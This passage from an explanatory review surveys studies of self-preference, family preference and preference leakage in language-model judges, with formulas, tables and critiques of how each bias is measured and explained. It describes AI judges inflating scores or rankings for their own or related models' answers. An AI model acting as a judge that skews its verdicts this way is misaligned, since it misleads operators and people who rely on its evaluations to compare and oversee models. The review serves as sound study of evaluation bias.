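where $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability from step 2 and $\bar{p}_{\text{other}}$ is the average from step 4. A paired t-test then checks whether the average of $\Delta$ over all such questions is above zero. For a judge that is merely bad at these questions, it should be close to zero.

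Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess over votes for other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
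| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose losing answers about half the time, whoever wrote them, as it would by choosing at random. This probably explains its high DBG score. If its answers were better than those of Llama-3.1-70B about 8% of the time, random choice would give it a score of about 42%. The finding that larger models make fairer judges therefore looks like an artefact. On MMLU, the trend is the opposite, and the excess grows with each larger Qwen2.5 model.

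Roytburg and colleagues report in their abstract that only 51% of earlier findings stay statistically significant against the baseline. Their full results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset, of which 28 are significant at the 5% level. A judge whose result is not significant may still be biased. For example, Qwen2.5-7B showed an excess of 9.4 points on maths and narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.051$), but the test used only 29 questions.

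*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also gives a figure of 89.6%, but defines it inconsistently. The abstract describes the findings that stay significant as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the self-preference remains. In the introduction, 89.6% is the average share of measured self-preference that poor judgment accounts for. This matches the conclusion, where only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. The lay summary on the conference website treats 89.6% as the share of reported cases without true self-preference, which conflicts with the 51%.

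The detailed results support the version in the introduction. Excluding the four results on news summaries, the relative drop averages 89.6% across the other 50 combinations. Some of these drops exceed 100% because the excess turned negative, and capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The figure therefore means that when judges voted for their own losing answers, they would mostly have voted for another model's losing answer too, not that nine in ten reports of self-preference are false.

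The baseline also has weaknesses. Two answers that lost to the same rival may not be equally bad, and a judge has good reason to prefer one that lost narrowly. The results were similar, though less precise, when the researchers limited the replacement answers to those with the same wrong result as the judge's own. For open-ended tasks, they still relied on gold labels from language models. The test also covers only questions on which the judge's own answer lost, so it can't detect self-preference when two answers are equally good and a small preference is enough to decide the winner.

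The same check weakens the case for step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned this way first. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they used the new baseline, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned.

### Comparing answers of the same quality

A method can avoid most of this objection if it also looks at how the judge treats other models' answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three trained people rate each answer, and then had the same nine models score all the answers. Leaving out some terms that adjust for the type of rating, their equation is

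$$\tilde{S}_{imj} = \delta_j + \beta_j S_{im} + \gamma_j \mathbf{1}[m = j] + \lambda \mathbf{1}[\text{same family}] + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{S}_{imj}$ is the score judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$, and $S_{im}$ is the human rating. $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. The self-preference is $\gamma_j$, the bonus the judge gives to its own answers over other models' answers with the same human rating. A separate term, $\lambda$, covers other models in the judge's family. An incompetent judge has a low $\beta_j$, which affects its scores for every candidate but does not by itself raise $\gamma_j$.

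GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers too harshly, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 for the strongest models, but average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of that size could change the order of two good candidates.

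The method depends heavily on the human ratings. All three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time, but most answers earned high marks, and agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28. Noise in the ratings makes a regression underestimate $\beta_j$, so $\gamma_j$ picks up some of the effect of answer quality. This would make strong models such as GPT-4o look biased towards themselves and weak ones such as Llama 3 8B look biased against themselves, which is much of the pattern the researchers found. Noise does not explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not a strong model. It is probably not the whole explanation for the other models either, because the main results held when scores from models in another family replaced the human ratings.

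The regression also assumes that judges and humans share the same tastes apart from self-preference. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression counts that taste as self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use pairs of equally good answers and need no human ratings for the measurement. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The bias of judge $i$ is

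$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both when it appears first and when it appears second. For the baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$, both answers come from other models. The researchers designate one of them as the target and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. A judge that chose at random would score about zero, so guesswork can't produce a positive result here.

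LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge, using 100 pairs in which one answer was far better. Of the 20 models, 13 identified the better answer at least 80 times. Six of those 13 favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did little better than chance on the 100 pairs. Both are capable models, so the prompt, which required a one-letter reply, is a likelier cause than poor judgment.

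Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, though they say it does. Their definition counts every pair of answers not written by the judge twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline therefore comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, regardless of its preferences. A judge that favours bullet points and also writes in them will choose its own answers over plain-prose ones at a rate well above the baseline, even if it would favour bullet points just as much in answers it didn't write.

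The equal pairs are also less equal than the 0.25-point threshold for a tie suggests, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer. These models, GPT-5 and Gemini, may also have their own preferences. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude will appear biased against itself even when it judges fairly.

### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Their main measure, calculated for each model and question, is

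$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the place that the model gives its own answer, with 1 the best, and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average place that the other judges give the same answer. $D$ is therefore the number of places by which the model moves its own answer up. A strong answer earns no credit for being strong, because every judge sees the same text.

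The study tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. In the main experiment, the models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Each model then judged all eight answers to a question, shown in random order with the model names removed. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without ties. A second experiment used 200 scenarios in which a model playing the doctor talked to a simulated patient. Including two smaller checks, the study contains 13,760 judgments.

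On the physicians' questions, the models moved their own answers up by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight did so, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average places in the table come from the published ranks and win rates.

| Judge | Its answers' place, other judges | Its answers' place, own ranking | Shift | Own score minus others' score | Own win rate |
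|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
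| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra's apparent self-preference depends on the measure used. It moved its own answers up by 2.22 places but scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. This makes it the model hardest on itself by score, but the one with the second-largest self-preference by rank. Both results make sense if Terra gives low scores to all answers and slightly higher ones to its own. The score difference mixes self-preference with general severity, so it estimates $b_{ji}$, the judge's total bias on a candidate, whereas a ranking depends on $d_{ji}$, the part specific to that candidate. Ranks remove the severity because every judge has the same eight places to assign.

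Ranks have a different limitation because an answer already near the top can't move much higher. The other judges ranked Opus's answers 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. That shift may understate how strongly Opus favours its own answers compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could raise its own by 3.7 places.

Random error could explain the two Qwen results. A judge that ranks badly tends to put every answer nearer the middle place, 4.5, which helps a model whose own answers belong near the bottom. Random error can't explain the other six results, because each of those models put its own answers above the middle, and higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, moved its answers from just below the middle almost to the top. The simplest version of the objection by Roytburg and colleagues, that the judge is guessing, therefore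 doesn't apply to these six. A subtler version still does, because Sol may have tastes or misconceptions that its own answers happen to match, and it might rank another model's answer just as high if that answer matched them too. Ansari and colleagues can't rule this out, because they did not swap in such answers.

The patient conversations are further evidence that guesswork does not explain the shift. The researchers cut each conversation off after two, four, six and eight turns and had the models rank all four versions. The average shift was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, smaller than for single answers, and did not clearly depend on length. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations of the eight models at two turns and the worst at eight, with its win rate falling from 72.6% to 29.9%, but at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did. At two turns, random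 error would have lowered the rank it gave itself, because its work was already well above the middle.

Physicians had not finished their blinded review when Ansari and colleagues published, so nobody yet knows which judges were closest to expert opinion. Sol may rank its own answers highly because it recognises medical merit that the others miss, but the same can't be true of all eight models. The places in any correct ranking of eight answers average 4.5, but the models placed their own answers at 3.4 on average. They therefore overrated their own answers by about 1.1 places on average, whichever answers physicians would prefer. The published average of 1.22 is slightly higher because each outside judge also pushes its rivals down when it moves its own answer up.

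Each model answered each question once and judged it once, so the study does not measure how much the results vary between runs. One of the seven outside judges always came from the same family as the model under test, which would reduce the measured shift if models in the same family prefer similar answers. The average shift was positive in every medical specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and differences this large between specialties could have arisen by chance ($p = 0.19$).

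### Whether rubrics help

Ansari and colleagues tested whether fixed criteria limit a judge's favouritism by removing their five criteria and asking for a ranking on overall quality alone. On 100 of the questions, the average shift was 1.26 places, close to the 1.22 with the criteria. The models ordered pairs of answers the same way with and without the criteria 91.5% of the time. The criteria therefore had little effect on the rankings, and the instructions allowed the judges to rank answers differently from how they had scored them.

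Yes-or-no rubrics are a stricter test of self-preference. *Self-preference bias in rubric-based evaluation of large language models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found, according to Ansari and colleagues, that the bias persists under such rubrics even when the criteria are fully objective. A judge can apparently favour its own answer even when it only has to decide whether the answer meets a definite requirement.

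From these two results, Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which compared five broad criteria with none. Self-preference can persist under a detailed checklist and still be smaller than it would be without one. An operator who relies on a checklist should measure the remaining self-preference, for example by having unrelated judges apply the same checklist to the same answers.

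## Preference for related models

An operator who stops models from grading their own answers still has to decide which other judges count as unrelated. A judge may grade a model from its own family, as when one Qwen model grades another, which risks family preference. Or it may grade a model trained on its output, as when GPT-4 graded Vicuna, which risks preference leakage. The two relations often occur together because developers commonly train small models on the output of larger ones in the same family. Each can also occur alone, so they need separate tests.

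### Four families judging each other

In an experiment published in September 2026, Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference using four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each in a larger and a smaller version. They took 194 prompts from three sets of open-ended questions and paired the families' answers to each prompt in all six possible ways. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. According to the researchers, no judge scored its own text, so self-preference should not affect the result.

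A candidate gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its score for a pair is the average over the two orders. A judge that names a different winner when the order changes therefore gives each answer 0.5. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_j$ is the effect of judge $j$, and $b_c$ is the effect of candidate family $c$, meaning the difference between its average support across all four judges and $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{jc}$ is the support judge $j$ gives $c$ beyond the sum of these terms. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so a judge's average support is always 0.5, which makes $\mu = 0.5$ and $a_j = 0$. By definition, the $b_c$ sum to zero, as do the interactions for any one judge or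 any one candidate.

If $P$ is a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, the obvious way to look for family preference is to stay within one row. One takes a judge's support for its own family $f$ and subtracts its average support for the other three. Those three families' terms add up to $-(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, so

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\left(b_f + \gamma_{ff}\right)$$

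The result contains $b_f$, the strength of the family's answers. A judge from a strong family will look biased even if $\gamma_{ff}$ is zero. The remedy is to stay within one column, keeping the candidate fixed and comparing the judges:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

Now $b_f$ appears in both terms and cancels. The table applies both methods to the published figures. The support for other families follows because each judge's four averages add up to 2.

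| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Difference within the row | Difference within the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

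Qwen's 0.160 falls by about half when the other judges' verdicts are the baseline. The Yi judge looks impartial when its row is read alone, but only because the other judges gave Yi's answers so little support.

The average over the four families is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The row method gives the same average because the quality terms cancel across families. It gives wrong results only when someone uses it to identify which judge is biased, which is what an operator most wants to know.

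The 6.7-point gap between related and unrelated judges is larger than the favour itself, because each unrelated judge in this panel favoured its own family, which left less support for the rest. Judges' support for their own family averaged 0.551. The four families must average 0.5 under any correct set of verdicts, so a better estimate of the favour is about 5 points. As with the eight medical judges, real merit that the other judges missed can't explain the favour in every case.

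Awuni and colleagues note that the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was 1.09 points in May 2026. This gap is not directly comparable with a judge's preference for related models, because the leaderboard uses one fixed judge, but a 5-point preference is large enough to matter in a close ranking.

Like other methods that compare judges with each other, the column method cannot detect a preference that all four judges share. It includes that preference in $b_c$ and so counts it as quality.

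### How well the result holds up

To test whether answer quality explained the effect, Awuni and colleagues had three language-processing researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They dropped one annotator under rules set in advance, partly because that person's labels barely agreed with the others'. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. The team then ran a regression on 248 of these pairs to estimate how much a judge's support for an answer rises when the answer comes from a model in the judge's own family. Adding the human labels to the regression raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

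This check is weaker than it looks because all four judges evaluated every pair. The related and unrelated judges therefore saw the same answers, and controlling for answer quality could hardly have changed the coefficient. The labels would be more useful for deciding which judge was right when, for example, the Qwen judge disagreed with the others about a Qwen answer.

A repeat with the four smaller judges gave 6.6 points. It used the same answers as the main run, but at higher numerical precision and on about a third of the prompts. Each family had only two versions, and both served as judges, so every answer in the repeat must have been judged by the model that wrote it in one of the two runs. If the main run was free of self-judging, as the researchers state, then the self-judging happened in the repeat, which was therefore partly a test of self-preference.

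The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and removing Qwen from the judges cut the main figure to 3.7. In over half the pairs, the verdict changed with the order of the answers. These pairs count as ties, which also dilutes the estimate. Controlling for how familiar each text was to the judge reduced the regression coefficient but did not eliminate it.

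All four model families date from 2024. The prompts were open-ended and in English. None covered mathematics or programming, where an answer key could show whether a judge's preference for related models was justified. The study also included no closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Newer judges

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, including closed ones, as medical judges. On average, these judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not separate family preference from self-preference.

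A rough separation is possible if one combines it with their earlier figure. Let $x$ be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where outside families put it, and $y$ the same for its relative's answer. The family figure is the average of the two. The self-preference figure of 1.22 used all seven other judges, including the relative. So

$$\frac{x + y}{2} = 1.27, \qquad x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

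which gives $x \approx 1.4$ and $y \approx 1.2$. On these medical questions, then, a model seems to have favoured its relative's answers almost as much as its own. The calculation gives only an average over eight models and can't show whether every family behaves this way. Still, it suggests that replacing a judge with another model from the same developer would have removed very little of the favour.

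Two other recent studies found smaller effects in the same direction. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were slightly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family. The regression adjusted for each judge's strictness and each candidate's failure rate, so it works much like the column method. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and a candidate, so some of the leniency may be self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges on the same candidate family and reported increases in win rate of 3.80% for Gemma and 2.63% for Llama, with large models judging smaller models from their own family.

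A shared method of generating text predicts a judge's favouritism less well than a shared model family does. Most language models write one word or part of a word at a time, while diffusion models refine a whole passage over several passes. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) treated these two types as families and found that two of its six judges were biased against their own type.

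### Descent through training data

For preference leakage, what matters is who wrote the candidate's training text. Li, Sun and colleagues call the model that wrote it the generator and the model that learned from it the student. Leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. The judge and the generator can be related in three ways:

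- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer built it by fine-tuning the other model or by training on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family.

The student need not belong to the judge's family at all. In the main experiment, the judge and the generator were the same model, and the students came from other developers. It had four steps:

1. Give the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and collect their answers.
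2. Train three copies of one student model, each on the answers from one generator.
3. Have the three copies answer 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 805 from AlpacaEval.
4. Have the three generators act as judges and compare the copies in pairs.

The researchers did this with both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from the base versions, which were trained only to predict text, because a finished chatbot might already have been trained on another model's answers.

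Suppose the students of generators $i$ and $j$ face each other, and let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of $i$. The leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right]$$

where $A(i,j)$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. As in the column method, the student stays fixed while the judge changes, so a good student does not raise the score merely by being good.

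If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the score is 20%. When the two students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much better. For example, win rates of 90% and 80% produce a score of about 20%, although the judges are only 10 points apart. Scores from different pairs of students are therefore not strictly comparable.

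| Generators, which also served as the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini, while the score for GPT-4o and Llama is near zero. This could mean that neither of these two judges favours its own student, or that they have similar preferences and each favours the other's student as much as its own. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only disagreement between the two judges. If their preferences are similar, a panel of GPT-4o and Llama could favour both students over a third model despite the near-zero score.

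The score depended heavily on how the student learned from the generator. The 23.6% in the table is for students trained to imitate the generator's answers. When students were instead trained on the generator's choices between pairs of answers, the score fell to 5.2%. When the student had no training and only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. Imitation seems to pass on far more of the judge's preferences than training on the generator's choices does, at least after a single round of training.

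In another test with student models of several sizes, the smallest Llama and Qwen models had the highest scores. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that a small model mainly learns the features that recur most often in its training text, such as format. If so, an operator should be most careful with small candidate models, whose developers also have the most to gain from training on a stronger model's answers.

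Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval, which uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, ranked that model one place higher than Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. It ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher. Li, Sun and colleagues take this to mean that leakage can have a greater effect than self-preference. But the comparison covers only four models, and the two leaderboards differ in many ways besides the judge.

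### Why leakage is hard to notice

Most developers do not publish their models' training data, so an operator may not know there is a risk of leakage. A model can also descend from the judge indirectly. In the experiments, the judge favoured a student that had been trained on another student's output and never on the judge's own text.

Li, Sun and colleagues found that the three judges could not reliably tell whether their own student had written an answer. When asked about single answers, the judges were right between 41.0% and 53.2% of the time, no better than chance. The paper contrasts this with earlier evidence that models can recognise their own text. A judge can apparently favour a student without being able to identify it, so an instruction to ignore authorship would probably achieve little.

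The students' answers contain traces of their origin. A small text classifier trained on examples from all three students correctly identified which one wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. An operator could use such a classifier to screen a candidate model of unknown descent, but would first need answers from models whose descent is known. Each student also learned from a single generator, and a commercial model trained on text from many sources would be harder to classify.

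### Judges that read images

Family and descent are hard to separate in models that describe pictures, because developers often build these models from each other's parts. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions, with and without human captions for reference, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread, then did the same for every caption writer. A positive value means that a judge rates a writer's captions relatively higher than the other judges do, though it does not show by how many points.

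All 12 models favoured their own captions. Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other, with positive values in 9 of the 12 pairings. These models did not all come from Alibaba, so checking developers' names would have missed some of the relationships. The pattern is weak evidence of a preference for related models, because chance alone would make about half the pairings positive, and another group of four models had even more positive values.

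The link to training data is clearer for the LLaVA models. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data and a component from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote. This apparent family preference may therefore be preference leakage. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although different companies made them. Without access to the training data, the researchers could not determine why.

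### Studies that found little or no favour

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found no family effect in health advice written in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families, answered each question. The researchers measured how far each judge scored an answer above or below the average of the three, then subtracted the same figure for human raters. They compared the results for judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer with those for all other judges. The human figure is the same for both groups and cancels out, so this is again the column method.

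The differences were +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama. The researchers repeatedly reassigned judges to families at random to see whether chance could explain these differences, and often got differences at least as large (p = 0.58, 0.71 and 0.95). Some judges were scoring their own answers, which should if anything have made the measured favouritism larger than family preference alone would.

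The null result is less decisive for Qwen and Llama than for Sarvam. If the tests were two-sided, the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.05 for Sarvam, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama. These rule out a preference larger than about 0.13 standard deviations for Sarvam, but not one of 0.15 for Qwen or 0.25 for Llama. The judges were also poor at this task, with scores that had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.18 with each other. That much noise can easily hide a modest preference. Several of the Sarvam judges had probably also been trained further on human ratings, which may have weakened any initial preference.

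In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026), language models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family. Li, Sun and colleagues' judges similarly failed to recognise their students.

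These results conflict less with the 6.7 points than they seem to. Mukherjee and colleagues and Garg used scores, while Awuni and colleagues made judges choose between two answers. Suppose two answers deserve 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10, and a judge adds 0.2 to the weaker one because it comes from a related model. The average score hardly changes, but the weaker answer now wins. When many pairs are this close, a small bias in scores can move the win rate by several points. The studies also differed in language, subject and models, so only an experiment in which the same judges both score and compare the same answers could show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging format.

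## Why judges favour related work

Researchers have offered three explanations for why judges favour their own and related answers. A judge may recognise who wrote an answer and favour that author. It may prefer text that is familiar to it, whoever the author is. Or its verdicts may favour the company that trained it. These terms describe behaviour and do not assume that a model has a sense of self. A judge "recognises" its own text if it can tell it from other text better than chance.

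All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different results in the same experiment.

| Explanation | If the operator names the authors | If an unrelated model writes equally familiar text | If a model from the judge's family writes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Self-preference grows, unless the judge already recognised all its own answers | No favour | Favour only if the judge mistakes the answer for its own |
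| Familiarity | No change | As much favour as for the judge's own text | Favour that depends on how familiar the text is |
| Loyalty | Favour for the maker's models grows | No favour | Favour, if the judge knows or guesses the maker |

Judges favour answers from other models in their own family, so recognising their own text probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could explain part of self-preference.

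### Recognising the author

The best-known evidence that models can recognise their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles from two datasets. They then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. The score in both tests was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the rest with 73.5% accuracy.

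The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from only 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition, including on the dataset not used for training.

Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries, which would make a stronger preference for them reasonable. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. The researchers also trained versions of the models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels or always answering "1". These versions fit the same linear relationship, which the researchers took as evidence that fine-tuning in general had not created it.

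If the control models, which learned nothing about authorship, fall on the same line, some other property may drive both the recognition and preference scores. That property could be confidence, because both scores are probabilities and the training on authorship made the models' answers more confident. A model that leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions would lean strongly towards it after training. Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot prove that recognition causes the preference. They also did not control for the quality of the summaries, so they cannot rule out the objection from Roytburg and colleagues that a judge might have voted for another model's losing answer just as often.

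Quality is a problem for recognition tests too, because a model may pick whichever text looks better as its own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models and found strong signs of this. Models were nearly perfect at identifying their own answers when the other answer came from a much weaker model. When it came from a stronger one, they did worse than chance because they often picked the stronger model's answer as their own. Models that chose their own answers more often when asked about authorship also chose them more often when asked about quality. But some recognition seems to be real. The researchers estimated how each model would do against another model with the same rating on the Arena leaderboard, and 21 of 23 model configurations had estimates above chance in the main pairwise test.

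The same study contains the best evidence that recognition can cause preference. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to 805 AlpacaEval questions. In the most effective version of the training, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of the seven versions.

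The researchers then trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's answers and afterwards ranked them 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim answers from the larger GPT-OSS 120B and ranked those 0.33 places higher. Getting better at telling styles apart in general would not explain why the preference moved to the new target. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, because the models were trained to answer a question about authorship and did not practise writing the other model's text.

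The training may still have taught the model something simpler than to rate an answer highly because it is its own. A model that has learned to choose Qwen's style when asked about authorship may keep choosing it when asked about quality. This explanation fits the finding that the effect was largest when the training most resembled the judging task. The experiment also can't show that judges without such training rely on recognition. In Li, Sun and colleagues' study, judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output, even though they could not tell which answers came from those models.

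### Familiar text

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on what came before. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average log-likelihood $\ell$ and the perplexity are

$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\ell}$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The more familiar a text is to the model, the lower its perplexity.

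The sentences "Walking every day can lower your blood pressure" and "Your blood pressure, if daily you walk, may descend" give the same advice, but the second is worded unusually. Suppose a model gives each token in the first sentence a probability of 1/2 and each token in the second 1/4. The average log-likelihoods are −0.69 and −1.39, and the perplexities are 2 and 4. If the model prefers the first sentence more strongly than a human reader would, familiarity may be the reason.

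A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, because it wrote that text by choosing likely tokens. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether this could explain self-preference, using Chatbot Arena conversations in which a person had chosen between two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in the answers' perplexity, which is lower for text the judge assigns higher probability, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group.

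Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. For these four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models prefer familiar text, and favour their own only because it tends to be familiar.

The evidence for this conclusion has two gaps. First, the researchers could not test their explanation on GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference in the study, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Second, the explanation does not fit oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that strongly favoured familiar text. It slightly underrated its own answers, even though they were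 more familiar to it than other models' answers.

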